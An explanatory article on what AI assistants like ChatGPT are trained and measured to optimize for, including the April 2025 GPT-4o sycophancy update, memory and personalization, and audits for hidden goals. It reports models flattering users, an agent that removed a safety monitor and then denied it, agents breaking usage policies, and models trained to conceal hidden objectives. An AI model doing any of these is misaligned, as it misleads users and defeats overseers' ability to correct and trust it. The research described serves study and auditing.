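# Telling users what their AI assistant is optimizing for

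## What does an AI assistant optimize for, and what does it learn about its user?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Each runs on a large language model, which learns patterns from a huge amount of text and writes replies one small piece at a time. People use assistants to draft emails, make sense of lab results, choose what to buy and talk through private troubles, so over months an assistant can accumulate a detailed record of its user. The companies earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that build the models into their own apps. OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT.

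To optimize for something is to adjust a system repeatedly so that it yields more of that thing. An assistant's objective is whatever its training, instructions and product design push its answers toward. It results from decisions that different people make at different times, mostly long before a given user types anything. The assistant's knowledge of that user also comes from several sources. The user can see only some of this, so a proposal to tell people what their assistant is optimizing for has to specify which part it means.

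### Where the objective comes from

Training does the most to form an assistant's habits. A raw language model merely continues text, and the company has to turn it into something that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first has the model imitate ideal responses. It then gives the model prompts, rates the responses according to a number of "reward signals", and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. A simple way to picture the rating is as a weighted sum:

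rating = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × user approval + …

Raising one weight shrinks the relative influence of all the others, even if nobody touches them.

Some of the ratings come from people, either paid raters or ordinary users. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Since people cannot rate everything a model writes during training, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. A model can also rate responses using written principles. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the company's statement of Claude's intended values to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic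 can train later versions on the results.

That statement is a behaviour document, a company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026. Much of the Spec concerns whose instructions take priority. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) put OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its other instructions, those of developers (the businesses that build on its models), those of users, and finally loose stylistic defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found this ordering essentially unchanged.

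A behaviour document applies to a model wherever it runs, while a system prompt applies to one product. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and users usually do not see it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that users may not know such messages exist and that "their goals may not align with the developer's goals." Lawfare, a legal and security publication, reports that Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private.

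Companies also use metrics to judge their products. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about how long people spend in the product than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It added that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and that satisfied users will decide to subscribe. Such metrics can shape an assistant even if they aren't used in training. Engineers produce several candidate versions, test them on small groups of users, and release one. If they choose by return rate, they will release a version that brings people back, regardless of what each candidate was trained to do.

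The need for revenue underlies all of this. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the model "central to Anthropic's commercial success", which pays for its research. OpenAI's 2025 Spec barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. Such a rule governs how the model reasons about a reply, but not the managers who choose the measures, the weights and the version to release, and who answer to a business that needs paying customers.

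### Stated and effective objectives

A company's stated objective is what it says the assistant should achieve. The effective objective is what the training signals and product decisions reward, regardless of what anyone intended. The two visibly diverged in April 2025.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, when the company released an update to GPT-4o on April 25. The updated model, then ChatGPT's default, flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It patched the system prompt late that Sunday and began withdrawing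 the update on Monday.

Selection among versions also contributed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in trials preferred the flattering version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off and too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting a model that flattered users. The Spec available that weekend described OpenAI's intentions accurately but was a poor description of the product.

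It is partly fair to treat the episode as a bug that the company fixed in days. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report a test they ran for OpenAI, in which GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72% of prompts and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. But the pressure behind the episode remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in December chief executive Sam Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", a method that had markedly raised daily use. Altman believed the company had dealt with the method's worst effects. His memo shows why a company would keep returning to that source of training data, but it is not evidence that later models flatter people.

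A model's behaviour can also differ from its developer's published guidelines for more mundane reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several: training lags behind revisions of the document, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give right answers in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Anthropic likewise warns in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

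"Effective objective" is shorthand for what the company's training process selected a model's habits for. The term can wrongly suggest that the model checks its approval rate before replying. In an unfamiliar situation, the model's habits may serve neither the stated aim nor the rewarded one.

### What the assistant knows about its user

An assistant's most obvious source of information about its user is what the user has typed or uploaded in the current conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process in full, ChatGPT drops part of it, and OpenAI notes that the user may not realize which parts were dropped. Another source is custom instructions, such as a preference for short answers, which the user writes once and which apply to every conversation.

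The stored profile is what the assistant keeps in writing between conversations, including saved memories and summaries of past chats. Users write little of it themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without a detectable request. With the user's permission, an assistant may also have access to outside accounts such as email, calendars and files, which can hold years of material that the user never thought of telling an assistant.

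Besides the written record, there is an inferred profile, which is what the model represents internally about a user during a conversation without writing it down. Vocabulary, spelling and choice of question hint at age, education or income, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can pick up on these hints. An advertising profile differs from both because its purpose is to choose advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model in ChatGPT interprets what the user wants across several messages, and the system then runs an auction for the ad placement.

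Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Spec has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work such information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also removes the cue that the assistant is using a user's profile.

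### One question about a mattress

Suppose a user on ChatGPT's free plan mentioned a bad back and a tight budget in a conversation last spring. Today, the user starts a new conversation and asks only which mattress to buy.

Whether the user's bad back and budget affect the answer depends first on whether the stored profile includes them. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save health details unprompted, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the stored memories of 35% of their participants, so the bad back may well be there. If the profile includes both facts, it makes sense for the model to recommend a supportive mattress at the low end of the price range. The user could find both entries in the memory settings, but the answer might not mention them, and the user could then mistake personalised advice for general advice about mattresses.

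Other sources may add to this or conflict with it. A custom instruction to be brief might lead the assistant to leave out a paragraph on return policies. A connected mailbox might contain a receipt for a king-size bed frame, which settles the size, or for an expensive holiday, which suggests the tight budget is out of date. The model may also estimate the user's means from the wording of the question and suggest prices to match. The user can reread the custom instruction and search the mailbox, but can't find the estimate on any settings page.

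The layers of the objective affect the same answer. Suppose the user goes on to say that a $2,000 mattress looks tempting. A model whose training gave heavy weight to thumbs-up clicks would tend to praise the idea, while one trained with a different weighting would bring up the budget. Users can't see how the training signals were weighted, but they can read the behaviour document, which is public. Its 2025 edition includes a similar case in which a free-plan user with little money asks about upgrading ChatGPT, and the approved reply suggests that the free plan may be enough.

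That example concerns OpenAI's own revenue, but a mattress seller's revenue can also influence the recommendation if the customer asks in a retailer's app that runs on the same model. In another of the 2025 Spec's examples, a shop called Acme instructs the model not to mention other stores and to steer customers toward Acme's products, and OpenAI treats following those instructions as correct. The customer would get a recommendation from a narrowed range and would not see the instructions. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

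Product measures would probably affect how the assistant words its reply more than which mattress it recommends. One candidate version might answer and stop, while another ends by offering to compare three more mattresses tomorrow. If OpenAI releases the second version because it brings users back more often, users get the offer and never learn that the two versions were compared.

Users may see a sponsored placement with the answer, but they don't see the auction behind it. Shopping is a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. Southern (2026) reports in *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* that most responses named no brand. A reply is therefore quite likely to describe a type of mattress next to an advertisement that names a brand.

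Suppose the reply recommends one particular $400 mattress. The same wording could result from the user's saved budget, a guess about their income, the brand's frequent appearance in the reviews the model trained on, or, in the retailer's app, a hidden instruction.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

Most public argument about explaining algorithms to users developed around recommender systems, which select or order the items a user sees. A typical social media feed gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or reply to each, combines the predictions into a weighted score, and sorts the posts by that score. Because other people have already written the posts, the company can explain why one ranks above another, and a user who distrusts the order can scroll down or sort by date.

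Dash and colleagues contrast traditional platforms, which mediate between people who make content and people who consume it, with assistants, which are active participants that can craft arguments and frame choices. An assistant writes the answer itself, and each word depends on everything the model has read up to that point. When it recommends the $400 mattress, there may be no list of forty mattresses with scores behind the reply, and the user cannot scroll down to see which one came second.

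Companies also use weighted scores for assistants, but they apply them during training, mostly to responses to other people's prompts. By the time a user asks the mattress question, the effect of those scores is spread through the model's billions of internal numbers. Items are still ranked when the assistant searches the web, displays a row of products or runs an advertising auction, and the company could explain those rankings much as a feed's operator would. For the prose of the answer, the company can most readily list the inputs, such as the saved memories, the system prompt and the pages the model retrieved. That list would tell the mattress buyer that the bad back was among the inputs, but not how much it affected the answer.

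## What do companies say their assistants are optimizing for?

A user who wants to know what shapes an assistant's answers has to start with what its maker chooses to publish. Companies publish short posts for the general public, long documents about how the assistant should behave and, in a few cases, the system prompts themselves. Such a statement is useful to an ordinary person if it is specific enough that it could turn out to be false, covers what really shapes the answers, and reaches that person.

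### A short post about ChatGPT

OpenAI gave its most direct answer in an August 2025 post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for. The stated goal is to help people make progress, learn something or solve a problem, "and then get back to your life." OpenAI added that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, since it can now book a doctor's appointment or summarize an inbox while the user does something else. It also promised that ChatGPT would soon help people weigh questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving a verdict.

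OpenAI's explanation is easy to follow, but it leaves unclear how much return visits count relative to giving people what they came for. Whether people got what they came for is hard to observe, because someone who got a good answer and someone who gave up in frustration both close the app. OpenAI does not explain how it tells them apart. Return visits are easy to count, so they are likely to carry more weight in a dispute over which version to release.

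OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." People do sometimes return for that reason, but they also return out of habit or because yesterday's answer didn't work. In trials before the April 2025 update, they came back more often to the version that flattered them. OpenAI acknowledges that update in the post and says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It doesn't name a measure, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether its measurement has improved.

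In the post, OpenAI argues that users can trust it because "our goals are aligned with yours," since people will subscribe if ChatGPT helps them. ChatGPT had no advertising at the time. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), OpenAI launched advertisements in February 2026, and users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer daily messages on the free one. By the end of August, OpenAI reported advertising revenue running at $1 billion a year. OpenAI can now earn money from free users who see advertisements, even if they are never satisfied enough to subscribe.

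Part of the argument still holds. In Ji and colleagues' economic model, better service raises the return on advertising, so a company that relies on advertising revenue still has a reason to be useful. But they also assume that advertising reduces how much of an AI model's capability reaches the user as help, for instance when a sponsored comparison favours a product that fits the user less well. The 2025 post doesn't address that conflict because it was written before the conflict arose.

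### What the Model Spec rules out

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec has a section called "No other objectives", and it is a good deal stricter than the post. Under it, the model may pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and from the instructions that properly apply to it. OpenAI lists examples of goals the model must not adopt:

- revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other makers of language models
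- self-preservation, avoiding shutdown, or gathering resources such as computing power and data
- enforcing laws or morality on its own initiative

The model may consider such things only as a means of following its instructions. The section has "root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so users, app makers and OpenAI's system messages cannot override it.

This rule is specific enough that outsiders could check whether ChatGPT follows it. ChatGPT would break the rule if it urged a free-plan user who is short of money to upgrade, though it may recommend a paid plan that clearly fits a user's stated goals and circumstances. A journalist with a free account could test a few dozen variations of this scenario in an afternoon.

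The rule is narrower than its title suggests. It covers the revenue of companies that make language models, but not the revenue of the business whose app the customer is using. The model is also supposed to follow that business's instructions, so selling its products becomes a legitimate goal, and the Acme shop's assistant can steer customers without breaking the rule. OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude partly because it trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. But customers won't take their business elsewhere over steering they don't notice, and one who never sees the instructions may conclude that Acme had the best mattress.

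The 2025 list does not mention time or engagement either. In March 2026 OpenAI described the section as committing it to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI may have amended the text in between, or it may have read the list, which is expressly open-ended, as already covering time. Either way, the scope of the commitment depends on what counts as "non-beneficial". The post offers no test for distinguishing, for example, an hour of algebra tutoring, which presumably benefits the user, from an hour of flattery about a business plan, which presumably doesn't.

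OpenAI discloses one interest of its own. The 2025 Spec opens by listing three purposes, one of which is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. According to the March 2026 post, the model should not pursue these purposes as goals, but they help settle ambiguous cases. A cautious answer to a legal or medical question may therefore be partly meant to protect OpenAI. Readers would not learn this from the August post, which presents OpenAI's goals as the user's own.

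### What OpenAI promises to tell people

In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to giving users of its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior." It intends to do this mainly by publishing the Spec. It also promises further transparency when it adapts the model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages or to comply with local law, but it doesn't define "significant" or say what form this further transparency would take.

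OpenAI also commits to limits on personalization, which may change the Spec's loosest defaults, such as tone, but must never override anything ranked above them, including truthfulness and objectivity. A saved memory of a tight budget may thus change which mattress ChatGPT recommends, but it shouldn't make ChatGPT less honest about that mattress's faults. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but does not require it.

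The Spec deliberately omits much of what shapes an answer. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation". It describes intended behaviour and leaves out the training recipe, some internal policy distinctions, and the workings of product features such as memory. It also doesn't include the weights on the reward signals or the return rates. The August post includes the return rates, but it gives none of the rules and doesn't mention the Spec.

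### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI left the Spec's promises on transparency in place when it rewrote the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz, who compared the two editions, found the set of principles that contains them unchanged, but the description of the goal is different. The 2025 edition emphasized whose instructions prevail, while the new one starts from "faithfulness to human intent", the first of its five values. The others are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency (people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves), and care. OpenAI says it changed the emphasis because more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

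In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI calls it a failure when a model "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or to more time to think, and it may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

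After the flattery of 2025, it is good to have this in writing, but it is harder to check than a rule about instructions because intent, unlike an instruction, leaves no record to compare with the answer. If a model brings up the budget when someone is considering a $2,000 mattress, it could be serving that person's intent or second-guessing it, and it may not be clear from the transcript alone which.

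Some of the new text is easier to test. Newsroom America reports that users may ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer this wish from what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. Flattery is partly a matter of style, so this change gives users' preferences more influence over it, although relying on those preferences led OpenAI to make mistakes in this area in 2025. The model should still approach questions objectively by default.

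Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious fault for the public, because someone who wants to know how the model weighs a user's wishes against that user's interests learns little from cases where the two coincide.

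The most important addition for disclosure concerns personal context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes the new principles. The model should distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred, and it must not claim to have saved or deleted something when it doesn't know. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. If they ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and accurately.

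The mattress buyer can therefore ask whether a saved budget played a part, but first has to suspect that it did, which is less likely when the model uses such details without any indication. The buyer also has to rely on the model's account of itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier OpenAI had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A question about mattresses has much lower stakes, but the incident is a reason not to treat the model's answer as final.

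### Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more a description of character than a set of rules, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's revision may have widened this contrast. The constitution is blunter about engagement than the October 2025 Spec's list of forbidden goals. Anthropic writes that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person is, someone people return to because they get something of value.

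Anthropic does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, or to give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising people. It does want Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company. This resembles OpenAI's "license to operate", except that Anthropic asks the model itself to weigh the harm. The constitution says Claude shouldn't seek engagement, but it includes no product measures, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic's managers count return visits or what they do with the figures.

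Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps. Anyone can search them for an instruction to promote a paid plan, but a statement of values doesn't allow that check. The published prompts don't cover apps that other businesses build on Claude, so a retailer's instructions would stay hidden. Lawfare describes other labs as keeping their prompts private, but xAI is an exception. It began posting the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit to the then-hidden prompt. The edit was only a few lines and involved no retraining, but it led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies.

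Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These safety requirements would do little to explain to a Copilot user why one product came up before another. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

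In a brief public description of its approach to the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should follow users' directions, adapt to their needs and safeguard their experience. These aims are so general that it would be hard to name an answer that clearly violated them. Meta has disclosed that it uses people's interactions with its AI to personalize advertising, as Ji and colleagues note. From this, users can learn what Meta gains from a conversation, but not what it trains the answers to achieve.

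The three companies with the most explicit documents compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal named | Helping people do what they came for; faithfulness to human intent | Helping people, within limits of safety and ethics | Human control, ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task |
| Goals ruled out | Revenue for OpenAI, self-preservation, enforcing laws or morality (2025 Spec) | Flattery, engagement or reliance for its own sake | Resisting shutdown, working around rules to finish a task |
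| Product measures disclosed | Daily, weekly and monthly return, without targets or weights | None in the constitution | None reported |
| System prompt published | No | Yes, for Claude's own apps | Not reported |
| Where a user would meet the statement | Company blog and the Spec's website | Company website | Published draft |

### What users meet inside the app

To read any of these documents, a user has to leave the conversation and find it. The October 2025 Spec is about 240,000 characters long, or roughly three hours of reading. OpenAI says that it writes the Spec mainly for humans, including users, and that one measure of success is whether people can point to the text when a model's behaviour surprises them. A long and exact document helps journalists and researchers do that on users' behalf. But they have to remember that OpenAI usually aims the Spec up to three months ahead of what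 its models do. They also have to keep checking for changes, because OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied an earlier edition, that it would not announce every update in a blog post.

Companies tell people much less while they are using the product. With its August 2025 post, OpenAI introduced a reminder that appears during long sessions. It tells users that they have been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break, with buttons for "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it contains nothing about what OpenAI measures. A user could tap "This was helpful", close the app and come back the next morning, and OpenAI would count the return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

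The choice between seeing advertisements and getting fewer free messages is more revealing, because it shows users that their attention is worth money to OpenAI. Someone who looks only at ChatGPT itself could learn from this choice how OpenAI funds the free plan, and still not know that the company tracks how often people return or that it forbids its model to sell them an upgrade they don't need.

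## Can anyone check that a stated objective is the real one?

A company can describe its assistant's objective sincerely and still be wrong about it. The company shapes the model's habits indirectly, by choosing training signals and tests, and the resulting habits can surprise it. OpenAI had already published a rule against flattery when its April 2025 update to GPT-4o unexpectedly made the model more flattering.

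### The April 2025 update, step by step

OpenAI says it tests many small adjustments to training separately, combines them into a single model, and then evaluates that model for release. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of these changes was the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

OpenAI had a sensible reason for this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also click thumbs-up on answers that merely please them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer about a user's weak business plan scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality carries 80% of the weight and approval 20%, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to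 0.65, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though nobody asked for it.

OpenAI has not published the real weights. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account of May 2 blamed a weakened main reward signal, but called this an early assessment.

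Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. In a user trial, people preferred the new version. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, so the trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy.

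OpenAI trusted the trial results over its testers' judgment, a decision it has since called wrong. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The company watched early usage over the weekend, then patched the system prompt and restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle, and it included too little detail in the release notes.

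OpenAI promised afterwards to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, to test for sycophancy before release, and to tell users about even subtle updates. In August 2025 OpenAI added that it had changed how it uses feedback, but it did not describe the change.

A good aim can turn into flattery even without approval clicks. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect and, for each one, trained one copy of a small model to favour it and another to favour its opposite. The copies that favoured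 the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% for their counterparts. The gap was modest but appeared for all 20 values. A company could truthfully announce that it trains its assistant to be supportive without noticing that this training also makes the assistant more sycophantic.

The same study weakens the popular explanation that human feedback inevitably teaches models to flatter. In three collections of human ratings, people chose the more agreeable answer only a little more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The margin was often largest where the user deserved agreement. These ratings didn't come from clicks in ChatGPT, so they don't rule out the April signal as a cause of flattery. They do suggest that the effect of feedback depends a lot on whom a company asks and how it words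 the question.

### Sycophancy with and without memory

OpenAI suspected that memory had contributed to the sycophancy in April. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Outside researchers have since looked for one.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 US college students, about 90 messages per student. They had five models give personal advice with and without this material, and checked whether the answers pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. A memory profile of the user raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama became more agreeable when it had the full conversations.

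Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users and measured how often the models gave unwarranted agreement to a user's claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

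The effect of a long conversation depended on its content. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by about 1.5 points, while long conversations with personal content raised it by roughly 2, even when they came from a different user. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. Because the researchers wrote the messages to elicit undeserved agreement, these figures show how sensitive models are to a profile, but not how often real users receive such agreement.

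*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, describes several ways a stored memory can lead to a bad answer. The model may repeat a strong belief the user once expressed, flatter the user's self-image, or defer to expertise the user once claimed. If the mattress buyer had once said that only a very hard bed helps a bad back, an assistant that saved the remark could later repeat it as advice.

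Outsiders can look for engagement-seeking in a model's replies, whatever the company says about its metrics. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for flattery, undue deference, humanlike pretences and "engagement hooks", which are tactics that prolong a conversation or bring users back beyond what they asked for. The best model released by April 2026, GPT-5.5, broke the researchers' requirements in 27.2% of checks, and Grok-4.7 lowered that to 13.8% in September. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6%, although it outperforms Grok-4.7 on general benchmarks. Violation rates were higher in conversations of several turns. Everyday rates are probably lower than these, because the researchers selected messages that had made older models misbehave.

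### Asking the assistant

The easiest check is to ask the assistant what it is optimizing for, but part of the answer is not in the model. The return rates and the weights on the reward signals are in the company's records, and the model can at best repeat descriptions of them from text it was given, such as the company's blog posts.

A model's account of why it gave a particular answer isn't very dependable either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged them only a minority of the time. In classic psychology experiments, people also confidently gave reasons for choices that demonstrably had other causes.

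More encouragingly, Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they were choosing between. The models could then report those weights accurately, and further training improved the reports. This is close to what the mattress buyer would like to know, which is how much weight the assistant gave the budget relative to the bad back. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models can accurately describe their internal states, but only inconsistently.

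Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such successes show a model inspecting itself. In one well-known experiment, a researcher altered a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected the change. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward an idea. Four open models often reported internal tampering in those trials too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

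The buyer can learn more by testing the assistant than by asking it about its objective, because a test doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Asking the mattress question several times with memory on and several times with it off would show whether the saved details change the recommendation. One pair of answers would prove little, because replies vary by chance.

### Testing behaviour against the published rules

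Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a whole behaviour document. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into test prompts, 20 for each rule, and had each company's own model judge whether its answers complied. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. All of those models are now out of date, and Google's rules came from a 2022 research project. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan says it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

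A low score can mean that a company worded its rule badly. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, for example, the model was supposed to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save the person's life.

OpenAI tested its own models against the Spec with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. Guo and Wolfe had GPT-5 Thinking grade each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, took the median, and counted only a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, scored highest at 89%. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute figures too seriously, since the prompts are simple and the scores don't reflect how important a rule is or how often it matters in real use. The test could easily miss a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users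 in April 2025, so many people would still encounter such a fault.

Sometimes a specification gives no clear standard to test against. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set one principle against another, and found thousands of cases where a specification contradicted itself or could be read in more than one way.

Results can also look much worse when assistants carry out tasks. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that every model tested took actions that its own maker's usage policy forbids. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%.

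These tests catch broken rules, but they reveal little about why a model behaves as it does. A model might never push an upgrade in testing and still have habits that its maker selected because they make users return.

### Auditing for a hidden goal

Finding out what a model's training selected for takes specialists, and researchers have tested how well they do it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, which predict human ratings. They taught it 52 supposed biases of reward models, rewarded it for exploiting most of them, and trained it to conceal the aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies,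 and it failed.

Four teams are a small sample, but an outsider investigating a commercial assistant is in the same position as the team that failed. Later work suggests that this position is difficult but not hopeless. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model. When it could only chat, its guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less. The investigator reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by chatting alone, because the models displayed them in ordinary replies. These are among the behaviours that users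 of commercial assistants have most reason to worry about.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its learned habits. They applied it to an open replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' study. With the add-on, the replica reported 16 of its 52 implanted habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the aim behind them. An accurate list of an assistant's habits may likewise leave out the objective that produced them.

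In all these studies, researchers had planted something specific for the auditor to find, but nobody at OpenAI planted a goal in April 2025. An auditor would have learned more from the list of reward signals, the testers' comments and the measures used in the user trial than from questioning the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors that kind of access, including to training processes, governance records and staff, under confidentiality terms. It describes four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, which the paper describes as not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper also warns that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems.

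Their proposal focuses on safety and security. It includes the risk of addiction to AI, which would give an auditor a reason to examine how often users come back. Whether the proposal would cover a retailer's instruction to favour certain mattresses is less clear.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

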